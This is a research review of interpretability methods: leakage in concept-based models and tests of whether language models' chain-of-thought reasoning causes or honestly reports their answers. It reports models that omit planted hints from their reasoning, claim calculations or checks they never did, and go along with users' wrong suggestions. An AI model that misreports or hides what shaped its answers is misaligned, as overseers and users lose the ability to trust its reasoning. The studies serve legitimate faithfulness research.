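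Replacing concepts with the model's own answers shows that the model uses more than those answers. The replacement changes no answer that a reader would see, so it should make no difference to a model that works only from them. In the energy-based model, any correction, even this one, makes the label predictor switch from the image to the concepts, and accuracy falls by 6 points. It falls by 44.5 points in a version that learned its concepts from automatic labels.

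The standard model is the opposite case. Its CTL is about thirty times higher, but its own answers made no difference to its accuracy. Its label predictor had trained on true concept values, so it never learned to use the extra information in the scores. Leakage scores measure the information in the concept scores without showing whether the label predictor uses it, which is what binding depends on.

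Parisini and colleagues found a related problem in embedding models, where the label predictor works from the vectors. When they gave the concepts more weight in training, the leakage scores of the displayed probabilities fell. But the vectors carried more information about other concepts, so someone who measured only the probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

A leakage score can also be low because a model has learned very little. In Debole and colleagues' test on 3D shapes, one model that had learned its concepts from automatic labels scored 0.06, but its label predictions were close to random.

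### Correcting concepts in leaky models

Leakage is most visibly harmful when people correct concepts. In the clothing test, the standard model's accuracy fell from 91% to about 60% as Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced its concepts with the true ones. The final accuracy was exactly what the true concepts alone would have given.

A model can predict concepts and labels accurately and still do badly once its concepts are corrected. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted every concept and label correctly on a set of 3D shapes. The models differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. When the researchers corrected every concept, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse.

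The problem may be common in models that learn their concepts from automatic labels, which are much cheaper than human ones. *Measuring What Matters* includes an experiment on photographs of 25 bird species, in which the concept labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The resulting model identified 84.8% of the birds, but only 44.5% after every concept was corrected. The same correction raised the accuracy of a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one training run, but the robot experiments showed the same pattern. With automatically labelled concepts, the standard model lost 14.7 points on the corrected robots when it received the true values and 11.3 points when it received its own answers, so most of the loss came from removing the hidden information rather than from the new values.

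Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts could increase the errors of standard models. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections. The choice of model hardly mattered on a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked little information.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can know in advance which ones a task will need. If the concepts don't determine the label, a model that uses only those concepts must make avoidable mistakes. People generally won't accept a much less accurate model just because it is interpretable, so a ban on leakage would make concept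 models useless for most real tasks.

On this view, leakage can be "benign" if the model keeps the information about the label that the concepts lack and stores each concept in a separate, identifiable part of its representation, so that correcting a concept leaves the extra information unchanged. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error on the label after all the concepts are corrected.

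The evidence comes from a bird dataset reduced to 22 of its 112 concepts. A model with those 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3% of the birds, while a model without leakage identified 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors and found that an average of 4.31 were the same. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point shared an average of 4.45. The argument is that people who call the model without leakage interpretable have no clear reason not to call the leaky model interpretable too.

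The argument about accuracy seems right. The experiments also refute the claim that leaky models can't respond properly to corrections. But a model, like the fan controller with an unlimited g, can respond to corrections even if its concepts don't restrict the label. Espinosa Zarlenga got an ordinary neural network to respond to concept corrections without training it to predict the concepts.

Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show that the concepts restrict the label either. Suppose that five concepts have a weight of 1 each and 500 unnamed numbers have a weight of 0.05 each. The five largest weights all belong to concepts, but if every input is 1, the concepts contribute 5 to the total and the unnamed numbers contribute 25. The accuracy figures suggest that the side channel matters a great deal, because the leaky model must have been right and the other model wrong on at least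 25.7% of all the images.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete set of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This is true of explaining why a bird belongs to a species, but not of explaining why the model gave its answer. If a label predictor uses only 22 concepts, a reader can work out every answer from those 22 values, including the wrong ones. Missing concepts make such a model less accurate, but they don't make it harder to follow how it gets from concepts to label.

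Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that complaints about interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics define the term. Restriction provides a test, in which an experimenter keeps a bird's 22 concepts, replaces its 500 unnamed numbers with those of another bird, and counts how often the label changes. If it rarely changes, the concepts determine most labels and the leakage is fairly harmless to a reader. If it often changes, the concepts only partly explain the label. A partial explanation may still help an expert correct the model, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do.

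The defence is more convincing for side channels than for information hidden in the concept scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues train their model to work even with its side channel switched off, so a user can run it with the channel on and off to see which answers the concepts alone support. Rounding the scores in the crow model would also remove the hidden information, but its label predictor would then label every bird as a raven.

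## Whether reasoning text causes the answer

A language model can answer from the question alone, without using its reasoning text. To test how much the text matters, researchers change it and check whether the answer changes. These tests don't show whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer, because a description can be accurate without affecting the answer.

### Cutting the text short

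In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced two tests that many later studies build on. For the simpler one, early answering, they had a 175-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each text off after its first sentence, after its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all of them, the later sentences probably made no difference.

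Averaged over the cut-off points, roughly 44% of answers to algebra problems differed from the answer the model gave after the full text, compared with 26% for questions from a logic exam and 2% for easy science questions, which the model got right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. Text can also change answers without improving them. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

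Larger models depended less on their reasoning text. When Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without the full text, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight sets. On addition problems, the text also had less effect on larger models, and less effect when the sums were easier. A likely reason is that a more capable model can answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning.

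Two further checks suggest that when the reasoning text affects the answer, it does so through what it says. Replacing the text with rows of dots made the model no more accurate than giving it no text, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. Rewording the text left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not using a code hidden in the phrasing.

Counting changed answers misses changes in confidence. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) instead tracks the probability that the model gives a particular answer. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens. If pₖ is the probability after the first k tokens and p_T the probability after all T of them, the score is

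CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 bit. Suppose the probability stays at 0.5 for the first half of the text and then jumps to 1. JS is 0.31 bits before the jump and 0 after it, so the score is about 0.16. If the jump comes a tenth of the way through, the score is only 0.03, although the text has changed the model's confidence just as much. A low score can therefore mean that the text did nothing or that it did its work early.

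*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a model's reasoning text after which the rest no longer affects the answer. It reports an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on competition mathematics. Corrupting numbers at a level of 20% left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs when the corruption came before that point, and in 95% when it came after. The later text often included passages in which the model challenged or rechecked its answer, but these also had little or no influence.

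How much the later reasoning text matters depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports experiments on eight open-weight models and seven benchmarks, in which the reasoning was cut off at points where the answer seemed settled. The removed text was mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but it included useful computation on tasks that needed a lot of it.

Cutting a text also removes information, which alone may change the answer. *CRoS* (2026) warns that this becomes a problem if developers use the test as a training reward. A model can earn the reward by writing less informative text and guessing more, since a guess is likely to change wherever the cut falls.

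### Planting an error

Lanham and colleagues' other test changes one sentence of the reasoning and lets the model write the rest. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The change clearly affected the answer, but a reader might have predicted 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%. Across the eight sets of questions, the tasks ranked in almost the same order on this test as on early answering.

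When an experimenter alters a middle step, it matters that the model writes the rest itself. If the text still ends with "the answer is 7.2%", the model may simply copy that line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models reading a finished text mainly follow the answer stated in it. If so, the middle steps of a finished text would look useless when altered, even if the model had needed them to work out the answer.

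Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided this problem in a much larger experiment. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The changes introduced either numerical errors, such as a wrong number or a plus turned into a minus, or verbal ones, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

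The main model was Gemma-2-9B, which produced 21,238 continuations. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy and the share of planted errors that led to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: wrong after error | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong after error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B: wrong after error |
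|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Planted errors changed Gemma's and Llama's answers more often on harder questions. Early errors also led to wrong answers more often than late ones. In Gemma, 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through.

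However, the original experiment used numerical errors only on GSM8K and verbal errors only on the other two sets, so the kind of error could explain the difference. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task.

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

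Both kinds of error changed more answers on the harder task. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. These shares average over many tasks, however, and the kind of error mattered a great deal on hard arithmetic, as the gap of 46 percentage points shows. A wrong assertion can be easier to ignore than a wrong number, which corrupts the calculation itself.

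The best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has the same format and Jia and Mu planted the same kinds of error. Gemma answered 93% of high-school psychology questions correctly, and the planted errors changed 7.5% of its answers. In college mathematics, it answered 36% correctly, and the planted errors changed 52.2% of its answers.

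The figure of 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people labelled 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. In the part of the sample drawn at random, they judged that errors had changed 24% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard, whereas the original labels gave 44%. Many of the original labelling mistakes came from automatic scoring of answers that were words or letters. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

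The DeepSeek model is small and learned from a larger model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Jia and Mu suggest that this training made it more likely to check its steps. But they planted the errors in the numbered steps it wrote after its thinking, when it may already have reached an answer. It also scored far below its published GSM8K accuracy of about 85%. Its low rates are therefore weak evidence about how much a reasoning model depends on its thinking.

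### When the model ignores the error

Jia and Mu sorted the continuations into three kinds. Suppose an experimenter takes the text "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" and changes the 3 to 7 and the 8 to 12. If the model continues with 12 apples, the error has propagated. If it writes that the problem gives 3, not 7, it has corrected itself. If it continues with 8 apples and no comment, it has silently bypassed the error.

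Whether a continuation counted as a correction or a bypass depended on how the judging instructions were worded. Jia and Mu first sorted the continuations with a simple keyword rule, then had a second language model judge the 3,952 that the rule had left unclear. They then had the judge model sort all 15,336 continuations without error propagation, using four versions of its instructions. The share classed as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of propagated errors could not change, because those continuations were left out of the comparison. Any claim about how often these models correct themselves should therefore include the judge's instructions. The two human labellers agreed best with the version that gave 89.2%, so most recoveries were probably silent.

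A silent recovery can mean that the text had no effect and the model took its answer from the question, or that the model compared the text with the question, found a conflict and based its answer on the question. In both cases the text led to 12 and the answer was 8, so the text didn't restrict the answer. But if the model was checking the text, it may still have relied on the steps in which it found no error.

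If a changed answer counts as a sign of faithful reasoning, a model that follows every error planted in its reasoning text gets a perfect score. According to *CRoS*, training a model to change its answer after planted errors can teach it to explore and correct itself less.

Much smaller models show how the two cases differ. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny transformers on sums with one intermediate step, such as

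2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The sums use only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wrap around, so 18 − 19 gives 96. In stepwise reasoning, the model takes its answer from the intermediate step alone, while in skip-step reasoning it takes the answer from the question alone. If someone changes the 18 in the intermediate step to 30, a stepwise model answers 11 and a skip-step model still answers 96.

The researchers randomly corrupted some of the numbers in the training data. When few intermediate steps were wrong, the models learned to reason step by step. They did so even with clean data, where working directly from the question also gives perfect answers, apparently because the intermediate step leaves one operation to do instead of two. When corruption exceeded a threshold, the answers came mainly from the question. The threshold was higher for prompts that needed three operations.

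In a single training run with 1% of questions and 10% of intermediate steps corrupted, the model moved from stepwise to skip-step reasoning, with a mixed mode in between. In the mixed mode, if the question and the step implied the same answer, the model gave that answer; otherwise, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit form of checking. Training with 10% of both corrupted ended in the mixed mode.

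One way to tell whether a model checks its reasoning text or the text has no effect on its answer is to record the probabilities of all the answers, not just the final choice. A planted error should leave these probabilities unchanged if the text has no effect, but should make the model less certain, at least briefly, if it detects a conflict. The probabilities are best measured immediately after the error, since a large model may become certain again once it has resolved the conflict.

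An experimenter can also change the reasoning text without making it wrong. Suppose the question tells the model to pick any number from 1 to 9, multiply it by 7 and add 4. The model writes that it picks 3, and the experimenter changes this to 5. The edit introduces no error for the model to correct, so a model that uses its text should answer 39. If it regularly gives totals that don't fit the 5, the text isn't causing the answer. However, few ordinary questions leave a choice like this open.

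For ordinary questions, the experimenter could select those the model gets wrong when it must answer without reasoning. If the model then recovers from a planted error on such a question, it must have needed some of the reasoning text, possibly text it wrote after the error. Jia and Mu kept every question the model answered correctly with reasoning, whether or not it needed the reasoning, so their data can't settle the matter this way.

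Evidence from inside the network was also inconclusive. Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's activations that predicted with 86% accuracy whether an error would propagate. But when they pushed the activations in the directions the probes had found, the behaviour mostly stayed the same. Even the strongest push changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

### Removing knowledge instead of text

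When an experimenter deletes a fact from a model's reasoning text, the model can still recover it from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights. For one sentence of the reasoning at a time, they trained the model to make that sentence's content words less probable, with a penalty that kept the model's other outputs close to the original. Then they asked the question again, without any reasoning text. If the answer changed, they counted the sentence as faithful.

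To check that unlearning hadn't simply damaged the model, the researchers gave it other questions from the same set. On average, at least 94% of those answers stayed the same, and MMLU scores barely changed. In tests of four models on four sets of questions, unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. Unlearning changed answers more often than planted errors did in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

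Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because a model that loses one line of reasoning may have another that leads to the same answer. But the model in this test gives its final answer without any reasoning text to read. A changed answer shows that the model used the knowledge in a sentence, and this could happen even if the written sentence has no effect on the answer.

The test also applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, where the reasoning text is least likely to be needed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the method with the same restriction. It counts a whole text as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer, which is a lenient standard for a long text.

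Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for shared concepts in the activations. They run the model on a question twice, once without reasoning text and once with it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, identifies the features active at the point of the answer in each run. The researchers treat these features as concepts. They remove the ones that both runs share from the run without text, and measure the fall in the probability of the answer:

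Δp = probability before removal − probability after removal

In five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared features generally lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other active features. The effect was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers. However, the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The features that mattered didn't always appear in the reasoning text.

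These results show that overlap between two sets of activations is a poor substitute for an intervention. They are less informative about whether the text drives the answer, because the researchers used only questions on which both runs gave the same answer and compared activations at the point of answering. Some of the shared features may therefore represent the answer itself, and removing those would lower the answer's probability whether or not the text caused it.

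### Prompt tokens and reasoning tokens

Researchers who have access to the network can also measure the influence of the text without editing any words. Jia and colleagues, whose definitions of sufficiency, completeness and necessity treat the prompt as a possible bypass, calculate a gradient for every token. The gradient g says how strongly a tiny change in the numbers that represent the token would affect the model's error on the answer. They then compare

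prompt share = Σ g over the prompt / Σ g over all tokens

reasoning share = Σ g over the reasoning text / Σ g over all tokens

A high reasoning share suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning text. The prompt's gradient includes influence that travels through activations at the positions of that text, so this measure captures influence that a person reading the words would miss.

The shares can mislead when the prompt and the reasoning differ in length. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with a gradient of 0.2 each, and the reasoning has 1,000 tokens with a gradient of 0.05 each. The totals are 20 and 50, so the reasoning has a share of about 71% if we leave out the answer's own tokens, even though each prompt token has four times the gradient of each reasoning token. Gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes, so they may not predict the effect of replacing a word, which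 is a large change.

Jia and colleagues also tried masking, which blocks the model's access to either the prompt or the reasoning text while it produces the answer, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. To compare the methods, they used two models that differed in how often their reasoning text acknowledged a misleading hint. The gradient shares ranked the two models as expected, but masking the reasoning text ranked them in reverse. The effect of masking the prompt depended heavily on how confident the model was. Two models are too few to validate a measure, but these failures are a good reason not to rely on masking alone.

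### Frontier models and reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models or, in Lanham and colleagues' case, a model from 2023. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 larger or more recent models, including several that only their makers can inspect. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone and counted how often it still reached the same answer. The table shows results for six of the models on two tasks, labelling film reviews as positive or negative and solving GSM8K problems.

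| Model | Reviews: changed without one sentence | Reviews: same from one sentence | GSM8K: changed without one sentence | GSM8K: same from one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
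| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, single sentences of reasoning rarely affected the answer. This fits the earlier finding that capable models depend less on their reasoning text when the questions are easy for them. Sentences mattered more for harder reviews, such as those with conflicting signals like terrible acting and a beautiful story. Removing a sentence of reasoning changed 35% of Claude's answers for these reviews, compared with 3% for reviews with a single signal.

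A model can depend on its reasoning text even if removing any one sentence rarely changes its answer. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the maths problems with reasoning and 2% without, yet removing any one sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. Several sentences probably contained the same information, so the model didn't need all of them. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", and take it to mean that the structure of the text helps while its specific steps are interchangeable. Removing one sentence at a time can't establish that, because a specific step can matter and still be removed without changing the answer if another sentence contains the same information.

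The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. Guessing would label about half of the reviews correctly, so a model that saw a single sentence should have matched its earlier answer far more often than 1.6% of the time. The model may often have failed to return a usable label, which the test would count as a changed answer. Another problem is that OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from customers, so the sentences presumably came from an explanation that o4-mini wrote afterward.

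Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model's answer depend on its written steps, because o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models had this training and scored highest. The comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways, and because Basu and Chakraborty classed Grok-4 as lacking such training partly based on how it behaved in the tests. They also found that models with high scores were more likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestion, which supports the worry that gullibility raises scores on these tests.

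Jia and Mu's results seem to suggest the opposite. Removing a sentence changed 91% of the larger DeepSeek model's answers on GSM8K, but planting an error changed only 5% of the smaller one's. The two results may be compatible, since a model can need its steps and still check them. Jia and Mu let the model keep writing after the error, so it had a chance to correct the mistake.

Following one model through training gives better evidence about reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a suggested answer that was right 75% of the time. They then changed the suggestion either in the prompt or in the reasoning text, measured how far each change moved the probabilities of the answers, and calculated

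(effect of text − effect of prompt) / (effect of text + effect of prompt)

The result is 1 if only the text matters and −1 if only the prompt does. It became increasingly negative during ordinary reinforcement learning, while training methods designed to route answers through the text mostly kept it near or above zero. The reward depended only on the final answer, and copying the suggestion earned it three times out of four. Reinforcement learning probably makes a model depend on its reasoning text when using the text is the best way to earn the reward, and teaches it to bypass the text when the prompt offers an easier way.

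## Whether reasoning text reports what influenced the answer

Reasoning text can cause a model's answer and still leave out what determined it. For example, if the prompt for the triangle problem includes a false hint that the sides sum to 32 cm, a model may copy the 32 into its last reasoning step and base its answer on that step without mentioning the hint.

Another model might work out the correct perimeter, 30 cm, add that it will defer to the hint, and answer "32 cm". Its text reports everything that influenced the answer. But if the model took the answer straight from the prompt, deleting or rewriting the text would not change the answer. Tests that cut or corrupt the reasoning would therefore give a better score to the model that copied the hint without saying so, even though this model's text is more useful to someone who wants to know why the answer is wrong.

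### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether reasoning text omits an influence by adding one themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team ordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and when it was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the arguments never mentioned the order of the options.

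Most later experiments put the hint into words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

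The score is the share of the kept cases in which the text acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young tried more explicit versions of the same six hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions. One kind of hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the main results. The table shows the other five.

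| What the hint claims about the wrong option | Switched answers | Acknowledged (main judge) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

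The models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size was a poor predictor of the rate. The number of parameters used for each token, which in some of these models is only part of the total, explained about 7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

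Young concludes that training and model family matter more than size. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same developer, rising from 74.8% to 89.9% for DeepSeek and from 56.3% to 68.3% for Qwen. But the 12 models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from them which part of the training made the difference. Size may also play some role, since the 7-billion-parameter model of the two OLMo models scored only 56.9%.

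Models were also least likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as a professor's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer, and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. Chance may exaggerate this difference. A model that is unsure of an answer will sometimes switch to the hinted option for unrelated reasons, in which case there is no influence to acknowledge. If the 186 switches caused by reordering the options are a rough guide to how often this happens, removing that many from the "earlier conversation" cases would raise their acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%, which would still be the lowest of the five.

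The results also depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the text relied on the hint to reach the answer. The second method counted any text containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", and referred only the remaining texts to a panel of models. A text that mentions the professor and then argues on other grounds can pass this method and fail the main one. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth, although Young describes the rankings as stable. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, probably because of the more explicit hints, a different judge and perhaps an updated model. The percentages therefore don't measure a fixed property of each model.

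People who see only a model's final answer learn much less about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap suppression, but a short answer may omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning.

### Influences that nobody planted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for omissions in models' reasoning on ordinary factual questions. It used pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. It tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question.

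In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to decide whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. In 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, but neither mentions a tendency to answer "no".

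Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model answered one correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, and if its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

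These rates are shares of all question pairs, while the much higher rates from the hint experiments are shares of only the cases in which the hint worked, so the two are not directly comparable. Unacknowledged switches make up about 10% of all the runs with Young's five hints.

Faulty recall, rather than the lean towards "yes" or "no", may have caused the errors. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a question's wording could affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts could then determine the answer. In that case, the text might accurately report facts that the model recalled wrongly. For the typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs don't fit this explanation, because the argument changed but the facts didn't, as with the river and the salt flat. Probes also detected signs of the lean in the activations before the reasoning began. In about half of the pairs, though, only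 the facts changed, which makes them harder to interpret.

On university competition problems, the same researchers found that reasoning text can not only leave things out but also describe work that the model has not shown and may never have done. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct, but the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step to be obviously invalid.

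### Comparing the text with the network

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the calculation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace which features led to a given output. Because the stand-in only approximates Haiku, they then suppressed those features in Haiku and checked whether the output changed as expected.

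In one of three examples of written working, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and tracing showed that it had calculated this. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and tracing found no sign of a calculation.

In the third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to match, whereas a suggested answer never stopped the model from finding that the square root of 64 is 8. The written 0.8 may well have led to the final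 answer, since 5 × 0.8 is 4. But the text presented 0.8 as the result of calculating the cosine, when the model had derived it from the user's answer.

Another example from the same paper is often cited as unfaithful reasoning, although it involves no chain-of-thought. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Internally, one group of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The example shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but not that reasoning written beforehand would have been wrong.

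Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published a selection of the successes. These cases prove that reasoning text can misreport a calculation, but not how often it does. The method also did not show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

If a text reports what influenced an answer, it should help people predict what the model will do when that influence changes. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test and then into a training method. A second language model, the simulator, reads a question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the first model's answer to an altered version of the question. Hase and Potts also run the test without the reasoning to measure how much it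 helps.

In some tests, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question leaves the cue out. All the questions have two options. The score is

√(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

where the hit rate is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognises, and a false alarm is an answer that it wrongly attributes to the cue. If the reasoning never gives the cue away, the hit rate and the score are both close to zero, however few false alarms there are.

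When reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites that reasoning to state the cue's influence explicitly. If the simulator then predicts correctly, the rewritten text becomes a training example. Training on these examples raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the hit rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

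In one test question, the model had to judge whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving for the morning. The user added, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model wrote that eating the donut was rude but minor, and answered "no". After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and would normally deserve a "yes", then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". The training made the flattery visible in the text, so a reader can predict a "yes" when the user gives no opinion, but it didn't make the model less likely to flatter the user.

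Training helped much less when the altered questions had nothing to do with cues. In these tests, a language model varied the original question, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or asking about something else. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning text. Hase and Potts also tested cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. With another model, training raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

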